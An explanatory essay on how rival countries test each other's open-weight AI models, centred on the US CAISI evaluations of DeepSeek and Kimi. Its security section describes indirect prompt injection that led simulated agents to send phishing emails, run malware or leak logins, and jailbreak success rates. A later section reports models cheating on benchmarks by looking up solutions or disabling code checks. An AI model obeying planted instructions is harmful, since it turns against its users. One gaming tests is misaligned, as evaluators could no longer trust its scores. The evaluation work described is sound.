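# Open-weight AI models as shared objects for testing between rival countries

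## What released weights allow a foreign tester to do

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up the model. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and outsiders can only send it questions and get answers through an online interface called an API. The DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, all from Chinese developers, are open-weight, while the strongest American models are mostly closed.

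Scientists in rival countries have started testing each other's models because governments want to know how capable the other side's systems are and how easily someone could misuse them. With open weights, an American laboratory can examine a Chinese model without asking anyone in China, and a Chinese laboratory that doubts the result can download the same file and try to repeat the work. Rival states rarely have identical copies of the thing they are disputing. Laboratories testing the same file can still publish different scores, and governments can draw opposite conclusions even when they agree on the scores. Careful engineering removes much of the disagreement over scores. Mediators and policy scholars have studied disagreement over conclusions for decades, in disputes over rivers, nuclear waste and a paper mill.

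### Running the model

A weight file is a very long list of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on the governance of open models, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritizes different aspects of its input. To run the model, a computer combines these numbers with some text, which requires powerful hardware if the model is large. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. One data-center chip has perhaps one or two hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so the tester needs ten or more chips working together. A university group without such machines can pay a commercial host that already runs the model, but then the group has to trust what the host says about which weights it loaded.

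The tester also needs inference software, the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. It has to reproduce the model's design exactly, and support for a new design can be buggy in the first days after a release. The tester must also match the chat format used in training, a fixed pattern with markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply begins. If a marker is wrong, the model will usually still answer, but worse, and with no visible sign of the mistake. Results also depend on how much randomness the tester allows in the choice of each word and how long the model may reason before it answers, and the developer recommends settings for both. Developers commonly publish all this with the weights, so they can easily object to the results of a foreign tester who ignores it.

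### Checking that two laboratories hold the same file

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint (64 characters on the page) from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single bit, even in a two-terabyte file, changes roughly half the fingerprint's bits. Two different files could in theory share a fingerprint, but the odds of an accidental match are about one in 10^77, and nobody is known to have constructed a match on purpose.

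A laboratory in Washington and one in Beijing can check in an afternoon whether they have the same model. Each downloads the release, which for a large model comes in many files, and computes a hash of every file, including the small ones that hold the chat format and default settings. They then compare their lists of hashes, by telephone if they like. Neither has to trust the other or the website that served the download.

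Matching hashes prove only that both laboratories have the same file. They are no evidence that the developer's own website runs on those weights, or that a laboratory used the file to produce the scores it published. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the weights differ, because saving the same numbers in another file format changes the hash.

### Why the same file gives different scores

If the hashes match but two laboratories' scores still differ, chance is the first explanation to rule out. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so a second run of the same test gives a somewhat different score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of hacking skills by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. If every attempt were an independent coin flip, which is the noisiest case, the standard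 error of the average would be √(0.25/350), or 2.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two laboratories' averages would be √2 times as large, or 3.8 points. Chance alone would then keep the gap within about 7.4 points 95% of the time, so a gap of fifteen points needs another cause.

Numerical precision is one possible reason that two testers get different results from the same weights. Testers and hosts often save memory by storing the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter, but the rounding slightly changes the model's answers. Even without quantization, different chips add numbers in different orders, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the last digits. Occasionally this changes which word the model picks, and the text after that word then differs too.

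The bigger gaps probably come from choices unrelated to the weights, such as the scaffold and the token budget. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. A good one lets the model run a program and read the error message instead of answering without feedback. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on a task. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million per run on its simulated attacks on whole networks. It also repeated the short-task comparison with 50 million tokens and a fuller set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. A tester who skips this check can't tell whether a model was unable to do a task or ran out of tokens.

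Elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, is harder to specify because it has no natural stopping point. AISI did no special elicitation and judged that its results probably understate the open models' abilities slightly. Between rivals, this error is a problem because it makes the other country's model look further behind than it is, and the developer's government can't tell from the score whether the tester was short of time or wanted a low result.

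A laboratory can deal with most of this by publishing its software version, precision, settings, scaffold and budget. It will be more reluctant to publish the questions. A held-out benchmark keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents the other side from rerunning the test, even though it has the weights. The laboratories could exchange questions in confidence, or each write new ones to a common specification, but either way they would have to talk to each other.

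### Four levels of access

A public API lets a tester fairly assess the product an ordinary user gets today, but it is a poor way to test the model itself. The host may run system-level safeguards, meaning filters and monitors around the model, and a tester may be unable to tell a filter's refusal from the model's. The host can also change the model or its safeguards, so a critic who repeats the work a month later may be testing a different system. The host can read the test questions too, which is a problem for anyone using a held-out benchmark.

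A developer can switch its filters off for a chosen tester. The tester can then measure what the model can do and how well its model-level safeguards (the tendency, trained into the weights, to refuse harmful requests) work without the filters. But the tester's questions still go to the developer's servers, and the access lasts only as long as the developer is willing to give it, which American and Chinese testers cannot count on equally.

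A foreign tester who downloads a model's weights can test it without the developer's involvement. AISI notes that users can run such a model privately, without sending data back to the provider, that the provider can't alter or retire it, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. A tester can also measure how further training changes the model, which matters because anyone else can retrain it too. AISI reports that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training. A score for the original weights therefore doesn't apply to the altered copies in circulation. It also doesn't apply to the developer's own chat service, which uses filters and monitors that aren't included with the weights.

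Nobody can recall weights once they are released. Özcan and colleagues stress that people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely and that licenses are hard to enforce. They mention the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the license forbade. This permanence is useful to testers because a developer can't withdraw the weights after an embarrassing result. However, AISI points out that it also keeps dangerous models available for misuse.

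With the training data and code, a tester could investigate where a model's behavior came from, such as whether the training data included a benchmark's questions or another company's model outputs. With the weights alone, a tester can find hints but seldom proof. Özcan and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data, and many releases that developers advertise as open leave these out.

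### When each side brings its own experts

In a one-sided test, a country designs and runs the test and publishes the results without the developer's country taking part. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek this way in 2025. In parallel testing, different parties test the same model separately and compare results afterwards. Joint fact-finding requires much more, because the parties to a dispute must agree on the question, the method, the experts and the wording of the result.

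Published weights are enough for one laboratory to test a model alone or for two to test it in parallel. Joint fact-finding also requires an agreement between people, and the best account of why they would seek one comes from environmental disputes. *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) describes a dispute from 1739, when residents of Philadelphia complained that tanneries were fouling a creek. Benjamin Franklin wrote about the health risks, and the industry's experts replied that moving the tanneries would disrupt trade. This pattern is usually called "dueling experts". Each side looks for an advantage in whatever the science leaves uncertain, and scientists who interpret the same data differently oppose each other in public. Their arguments cancel out, so the side that prefers delay gets it.

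Test results can conflict without anyone cheating. Lenard and Finlayson, in *The Role of the Scientist in Collaborative Environmental Policy Making*, observe that two objective studies with valid measurements can reach radically different conclusions if they answer slightly different questions. This can easily happen with tests of AI models. One tester may ask what the model can do at its best, while another asks what a user of the app gets. Both questions are reasonable, but an honest answer to one can look like a refutation of an honest answer to the other. Readers' biases make the problem worse. Ruell, Burkardt and Clark (2010), in *Resolving Disputes over Science in Natural Resource Agency Decisionmaking*, a review for the US Department of the Interior, found that decision makers give too much credence to interpretations that favor the outcome they want. The review also found that people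 trust information more when they had a part in obtaining it.

Lenard and Finlayson use Cash and colleagues' distinction between the credibility of information (whether it is scientifically valid), its salience (whether it bears on the decision) and its legitimacy (whether the parties trust it). Matching hashes help with credibility but do little for legitimacy, because a rival may accept that the file was the right one and still object to who picked the tasks.

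Joint fact-finding is supposed to supply the legitimacy. Karl and colleagues set out six steps: prepare, scope the inquiry, define the methods, conduct the study, evaluate the results, and communicate them. They also set three minimum conditions. All the main parties must help frame the inquiry and choose the researchers. A professional neutral chosen by the parties must run the discussions. The decision-making body must accept a written statement from the parties and promise to answer for any departure from their recommendations.

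Karl and colleagues present three cases as successes, but one of them did not settle the question behind it. In the 1990s, people in four towns in Maine suspected that the local paper mill was causing cancer. Residents, agencies and businesses formed a coalition, agreed with some difficulty on an epidemiologist, and limited the study to whether cancer rates were high, leaving aside why. When the study was done, they could not agree on what it meant, and neither could the peer reviewers they turned to. Nine of the coalition's ten members supported the technical report, which was released with a letter from the tenth. The process neither confirmed nor refuted the charge against the mill, but the towns did get a published range of interpretations, a cancer-screening program and a habit of working together. These gains are worthwhile but modest, and Karl and colleagues do not claim that their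 cases are representative.

The dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile is closer to a quarrel between rival powers. According to the blog Water Diplomacy, Ethiopia carried out its own technical studies without consulting Egypt and Sudan, the two downstream countries, which both challenged the results. The three governments then set up a panel of ten experts, two from each country and four from elsewhere, which met from November 2011 and recommended further studies in May 2013. Egypt wanted construction to stop in the meantime, but Ethiopia replied that the panel had not called for that. Agreeing on which studies to do, with what data and which consultants, took another three and a half years, while Ethiopia kept building. Water Diplomacy concludes that the dispute was fundamentally about trust, but still recommends joint fact-finding under a professional mediator.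 It cites a 1999 handbook chapter by Ehrmann and Stinson for the idea that the method can build trust between parties with a long history of mistrust, though on the Nile mistrust hindered the joint work before it could do so.

*Science and Intractable Conflict* (Ozawa, 2006) argues that disagreement over science is rarely what makes a conflict intractable. In the fight over storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the federal government defended its position with "sound science" and opponents attacked it with other studies, but much of the dispute was about whether one state should bear the risk for others that had used the electricity. Ozawa is more hopeful about disputes over the facts themselves. American wood-stove makers and clean-air advocates could not agree on a safe emission level, so they agreed on a plausible range and phased in stricter limits over time.

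These lessons apply only in part to the United States and China. Karl and colleagues assume that a government agency convenes the parties, usually because the law gives it the final decision, but no agency has authority over both governments.

Five questions also apply to tests of AI models. The first is who chose the question, since a tester can decide much of the outcome through that choice before running anything. The second is who held the model. If only the developer had it, everyone else was relying on the developer's account of what they were testing. The third is who could rerun the test, which takes the weights, the hardware, the configuration and the exam. Outsiders who lack any of these can dispute the result but can't check it. The fourth is who saw the result before publication. A developer that sees a draft can point out a wrong chat format in time for the tester to fix it,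 while one that learns of the result from a press release has every reason to object publicly instead. The fifth is how the other side responded. It may ignore the result, attack it, rerun the test or change its model, and those reactions are the best evidence of whether the test persuaded anyone who did not already agree with it.

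## The American government's test of DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by April the company was a political issue in Washington. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. It alleged that the company's app sends users' data to China, that the model covertly censors information as Chinese law requires, and that DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology. Scientists can test the censorship charge by running the model's weights, but not the data charge, which is about the app and its servers. They can seldom prove theft, because it would have happened before or during training.

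That July the Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of them. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The order appears in a passage about free speech and truth in AI, which also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and tells federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

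CAISI published its report on September 30, 2025. No government agency had previously issued a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The administration had chosen the question, and CAISI, an American agency, ran the test and reported the results.

### Seven models and nineteen benchmarks

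CAISI tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, the strongest of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the scores now matter mainly as a record of how CAISI tested the models and how people used the results. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

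CAISI tested the DeepSeek models by running downloaded weights instead of using the vendor's API, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Only open-weight models can be tested this way, so CAISI must have reached GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 through a hosted service. Running the DeepSeek weights directly kept private test questions off Chinese servers. It also left DeepSeek's own filters out of the measurement, so the results are only indirect evidence about the DeepSeek app, the version most ordinary users know.

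gpt-oss is the only American model in the test whose runs an outsider can repeat on downloaded weights. A skeptic in China could run it and the three DeepSeek models through the public benchmarks. For the other three American models, the skeptic would have to trust that the service still offered the version CAISI had tested. According to NIST, by 2026 CAISI was first reproducing one of the developer's published scores to check its own setup.

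### How far behind DeepSeek was

According to NIST's summary of the performance results, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking. That phrase could mean twenty percentage points or a fifth more tasks. The scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 follow-up on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, make the meaning clear. For comparison, CAISI included six of the seven earlier models in that follow-up, on eight benchmarks.

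| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Best closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 36.7% | 42.2% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| Cybench | Hacking-contest problems | 40.0% | 49.5% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 54.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 89.0% | 85.5% | 90.2% (Opus 4) |
| MMMLU | Academic knowledge in many languages | 82.2% | 77.7% | 87.7% (GPT-5) |
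| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 79.3% | 71.2% | 86.9% (GPT-5) |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 86.2% | 82.3% | 91.8% (GPT-5) |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 77.6% | 72.9% | 91.9% (GPT-5) |

On the software benchmark, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. The gap is 11.9 percentage points, but Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks, so "over 20%" is a relative figure. It is low for hacking, where the best American models solved more than 80% more tasks than DeepSeek's best on both benchmarks.

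The "best American model" also varies by test. Opus 4 led on software and GPT-5 on Cybench, so the comparison sets one Chinese company's best model against the better of two American companies' models on each test. GPT-5 solved 63.0% of the software tasks, only 15% more tasks than V3.1. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science benchmark and both mathematics benchmarks, by almost eleven points on one of them. On MMLU-Pro, the best American score was only 1.2 points higher than DeepSeek's.

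Against gpt-oss, V3.1 scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on hacking. Third parties can check this American-Chinese comparison most easily because both models are open. It is a fair measure of which country's open models were stronger for general use in the late summer of 2025. NIST's headline is about the best models from each country, which is a reasonable comparison for a government worried about the overall race. The scores describe DeepSeek's weights, at least as CAISI ran them, but "lagging" describes how far they were behind a model that CAISI picked.

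CAISI later searched its evaluation logs for cheating, such as a model looking up a solution online or disabling the checks on its code. NIST estimates that models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench and about the same share on SWE-Bench Verified. Unless the true rates are many times higher, cheating can't account for gaps of 12 to 34 points. There were bigger discrepancies between CAISI's scores and those that developers had published for their own models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that these were largest in software engineering, where developers' figures tended to be higher, and that CAISI attributed them to differences in agent setup, token budget, tools, datasets and chance. None of these causes is political, and two laboratories could investigate them together if the model is open.

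### What the cost finding measures

NIST also reported that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged that direct cost comparisons have limits.

The cost of a task is roughly the number of tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) multiplied by the price per token. If one model needs half as many tokens as another but costs 1.3 times as much per token, the task costs 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 times as much, a saving of 35%. The number of tokens depends largely on the model's weights, since some models reason at much greater length than others before answering. The price per token does not, because any company may host an open-weight model and charge what it likes,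 and a laboratory that already owns suitable machines pays little more than the cost of electricity.

The 35% figure therefore applied only to two models at the prices of the time, and it could change while the weights stayed the same. A buyer choosing a hosted model in September 2025 could use it, but it was poor support for any general claim that Chinese models cost more. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its American comparator.

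### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

The gap in security was much wider. One set of tests measured agent hijacking, which NIST also calls indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads as it works. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, planted malicious instructions in the material, and counted how often the agents followed them. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed them 12 times as often on average as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on a user's login details.

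A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. If one agent follows malicious instructions in 48% of attacks and another in 4%, the ratio is 12. If the second agent's rate were 2%, the ratio would be 24, although that agent's user would barely notice the difference. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none. That gap is obvious, even though the ratio is undefined because the second rate is zero.

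The frontier models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI's report also covered gpt-oss, which was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model. This result is more modest than the twelvefold one, but it still counts against DeepSeek because gpt-oss was also open and was weaker than V3.1 in most other areas. The hijacking result applies to the weights combined with the agent software CAISI used. A company that deploys DeepSeek can add its own defenses, such as asking a person to confirm before the agent sends anything.

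The other security test concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without the company's service around them, so the 94% reflects only the safeguards built into the model. The closed American models may also have had external filters, and if those filters blocked some requests, the 8% partly reflects them.

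OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful control because its weights are public, so filters can't be the reason it does well when a tester runs it directly. CAISI found that under a well-known jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests, while the American models, including gpt-oss, did not. OpenAI had evidently trained gpt-oss to refuse more robustly than DeepSeek had trained its models, and openness alone can't explain the 94%.

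The danger implied by the 94% depends on who is using the model. A company that offers DeepSeek to the public through its own website should worry, because customers can type jailbreaks but can't alter the weights. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, as CAISI acknowledged in its 2026 test of another Chinese model, published by NIST as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The same is true of gpt-oss, however low its jailbreak rate.

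### An objection from the open-source side

The most detailed public attack on the report is *The Demonization of DeepSeek* by Hartford, an American developer of open models. He calls the report a political hit piece disguised as science. Hartford has a stake in the matter because he makes uncensored models, which he acknowledges, but several of his points are about method and deserve an answer.

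Hartford's main complaint is that NIST didn't clearly distinguish using the company's API, which sends prompts to servers in China, from running the weights on one's own machine or through a third-party host. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open models, makes much the same distinction. Hartford concludes that NIST had no evidence of spying or backdoors, but NIST's announcement doesn't allege either. The spying charge came from the House committee and concerned the app. The weaknesses that NIST does describe (hijacking, jailbreaks and political content) are in the weights, so they are present wherever the model is hosted.

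His argument about the adoption figures is stronger. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and presented this as part of the case for concern. R1 came out that month, so the count starts from a low base. Downloads are also a weak measure of use, and downloading a model to an American server gives China no data. CAISI later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after release, had only 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss had at the same age. By those figures, gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

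Hartford also objects, wrongly, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The seven models included gpt-oss, though he is right that Llama and Mistral were missing, and one open American model is a small sample of how open models generally behave. He describes gpt-oss as very easy to jailbreak, which contradicts CAISI's result. Because the weights are public, the two sides could settle this kind of dispute by using the same requests and the same technique, but not while CAISI keeps some of its tests private. Hartford complains about that too, though CAISI has the usual reason for holding questions back.

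His last objection is that CAISI tested Chinese models for Chinese bias but never tested American models for American bias. Rerunning the September tests could not resolve this objection, because it concerns what CAISI chose to measure.

### Scoring political content

For this part of the report, CAISI asked the models 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. It then counted the CCP narratives that it judged inaccurate and misleading. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models.

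Ticong gives the rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2% to 3% for the American models. A fourfold difference fits the Chinese answers (12% against 3%), but in English, which most American users would type, the difference is about twofold. In both languages, the large majority of the narratives CAISI was looking for did not appear in DeepSeek's answers.

NIST explained its scoring more explicitly in December, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. It defined the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question from the set. This seems to mean that each question has its own list of talking points, and the model's score is the percentage of the list that its answer matches, averaged over all questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, close to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model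 CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic.

Very different models can get similar average scores. A model that includes a quarter of the official talking points in every answer scores about the same as one that includes none in three answers and all of them in a fourth. A user would probably notice the second model's behavior sooner. The score also depends on the length of the lists. An answer that matches two of four talking points scores 50%, but it would score 25% if CAISI added four more that it doesn't touch. CAISI had expanded both the questions and the lists since September, and NIST warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

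Refusals can also distort the results, because a refusal repeats no talking points. Unless the scorers account for this, a model that refuses every question about Tiananmen could appear less censored than one that discusses the subject and gets half of it right.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov 2026), a study for the model-testing company Vals AI, shows how much such choices in test design matter. Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five language settings, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. He scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers at zero. Readers can choose to count refusals as zero, count them as +1, or exclude them. Forcing the models to answer yes or no changed some results substantially and made the models more likely to reason about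 what answer the tester expected. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software typically made their answers less pro-China. Some models gave more pro-China answers when told they were working for a company in mainland China than when told the company was in the United States.

His results are more mixed than CAISI's fourfold ratio suggests. Chinese models generally gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, consistent with the Kimi result, but some openly criticized Beijing. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited United Nations documentation. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives, and OpenAI's latest image model was among those that inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer and instead endorsed the official position, which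 is harder for a user to notice than a refusal.

American models also lean somewhat more toward Beijing when they answer in Chinese. *Model Audit*, an academic comparison of commercial models from both countries, found that every model answered more favorably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. American developers presumably did not train for this, so a likelier cause is the text that models learn from, since much Chinese-language writing about China's leaders passes through state media or censors. Ozerov found that the gap between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones, so the source text is probably only part of the explanation for Kimi's 26%. A tester who wants to isolate what the developer added has to ask an American model the same questions in Chinese, and CAISI included American models for comparison.

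Other testers disagree about whether language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on three Chinese chatbots, used more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found nearly identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The chatbots' hosts may run filters that work in every language, which a test of the weights alone would miss. The difference may also come from the choice of models and topics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries, and found that Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter. So one could describe Kimi as 7%, 26% or 33% aligned with the party. These figures are compatible because the tests differ in language, subject and unit of counting.

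### Which answers count as defects

If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory ran the same 190 questions on the same model file with the same settings, they should get much the same answers, apart from differences due to chance. They could agree on how often a given claim appears in those answers, but they would still disagree about whether the answers showed something wrong with the model.

Some Chinese tests can require answers that CAISI marks as faults. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes Chinese benchmarks that check whether a model is politically correct by official standards, and reports that developers have used them on DeepSeek and Qwen but not on Western models such as Llama. The clearest case of the conflict is R1-0528. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that it was the most strictly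 controlled DeepSeek release to that date, with template responses in the government's own wording. CAISI rated the same model the most secure of the three against attack. A Chinese regulator could regard both the stricter control and the better security as improvements.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence can in principle resolve it. A model that denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is wrong by any standard historians would accept, although a laboratory in China could hardly sign a joint statement saying so. Other questions, such as which government should rule Taiwan, are about what ought to happen, and evidence about the law and the history cannot settle them. Some official talking points are also true. For example, the party often says that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and this is accurate. A model that mentions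 it should not lose points under CAISI's September standard of "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, but it might under a score for alignment with talking points.

Ozerov is open about this problem. He defines a response as leaning toward China if it agrees with official positions, presents the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favors government authority as a matter of principle. Readers with another perspective can see exactly where they disagree. A joint test could label responses this way, with each side stating its standard and both publishing the answers, without the parties having to agree on a single score.

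Published weights allow researchers to run a test that relies less on political judgment. They can look for gaps between what a model has learned and what it normally tells users, in American models as well as Chinese ones. Chinese models, for example, sometimes correctly answer a question that they usually refuse or answer falsely, which indicates that the knowledge is in the weights and that training has taught the model to withhold it. A critic of the censorship would call such a gap dishonest. A defender could answer that the developer intended the model to withhold some information, just as an American developer intends its model to withhold instructions for a weapon. People still have to decide whether a particular gap is justified.

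Researchers can also try to train the political content out of the model, which they could not do with only the DeepSeek app. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. Ozerov found retrained versions of Qwen that leaned less toward Beijing, though the original lean sometimes still appeared.

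Hartford's complaint about American bias is fair, even though Beijing's rules and Washington's preferences differ greatly in how far they bind developers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares R1 with an OpenAI model, cites work by Potter and colleagues that found that general-purpose English-language models lean toward the Democratic Party. In that work, five turns of conversation moved undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points. A Chinese laboratory that tested gpt-oss for political bias would be doing what CAISI did to DeepSeek, and would have the same right to choose its questions.

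### "American vs. adversary AI"

Most people learned of the findings from NIST's announcement, which opens with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He called the report a groundbreaking evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". He added that the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and that setting the standards will help keep America in the lead.

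CAISI's own wording is more careful. NIST writes that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. CAISI described its findings as preliminary and limited to the areas it had tested, and Hansen's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* presents such disclaimers alongside Lutnick's words. "Trailing far behind" fairly describes the hacking scores but not the MMLU-Pro results, where the gap was 1.2 points. The test also does not support the broad warning about foreign AI, because all seven models were American or Chinese, and weaknesses in three models from one company are not evidence about other developers' models.

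Politicians quickly used the report. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped it would win support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The hijacking and censorship results give that bill some support, since the app presumably runs on similar weights, but they don't support the argument about data going to China, which CAISI did not test. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies called the Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", after the telecoms company whose equipment Washington restricted over fears of spying. CAISI had not tested the models for spying.

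The measurements may still be right. A Chinese laboratory could rerun the public benchmarks on V3.1 and gpt-oss and might well confirm most of them. But the test was not a joint inquiry as Karl and colleagues describe it, in which the parties help to frame the question and choose the researchers. An American cabinet secretary presented the result as a victory over an adversary, and CAISI does not claim to be neutral between the two countries. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST lists its duties as including guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

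NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that December had a different tone. NIST wrote that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still trailed the leading American ones, and that the growing number of strong Chinese developers showed depth in the country's AI sector. On a mathematics contest, Kimi scored 93.1%, beating every American model in the comparison, including GPT-5, which scored 91.8%. NIST published the results without a statement from the Secretary and did not use the word "adversary".

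## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the dispute over eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its MIT license lets anyone use the weights for almost any purpose. A week later, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own tests of the same model gave more favorable results. CAISI interpreted them as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

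DeepSeek itself said that V4 Pro trailed the best models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates the gap in reasoning at "approximately 3 to 6 months" and acknowledges that open models still lag closed ones as coding agents. DeepSeek also tested the model on 30 private coding tasks drawn from its engineers' work. V4 Pro passed 67% of them and Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, passed 70%, a difference of one task. Both sides therefore agreed that V4 Pro was behind and disagreed only about how many months, a narrower dispute than the headlines suggested.

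The impression of parity comes from the main table in DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro fixed 80.6% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and its rating in programming contests was slightly above GPT-5.4's. But the table also includes Apex, a very hard mathematics test on which V4 Pro scored 38.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 54.1%. The choice of rivals helped too. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter review, points out that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already out by the time of the release, and calculates that V4 Pro trailed them by 3 to 15 points on the tests they shared. (On BrowseComp, a web-search test, it trailed GPT-5.5 by only one.)

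### Three tests make most of the difference

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Three of them account for nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
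| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
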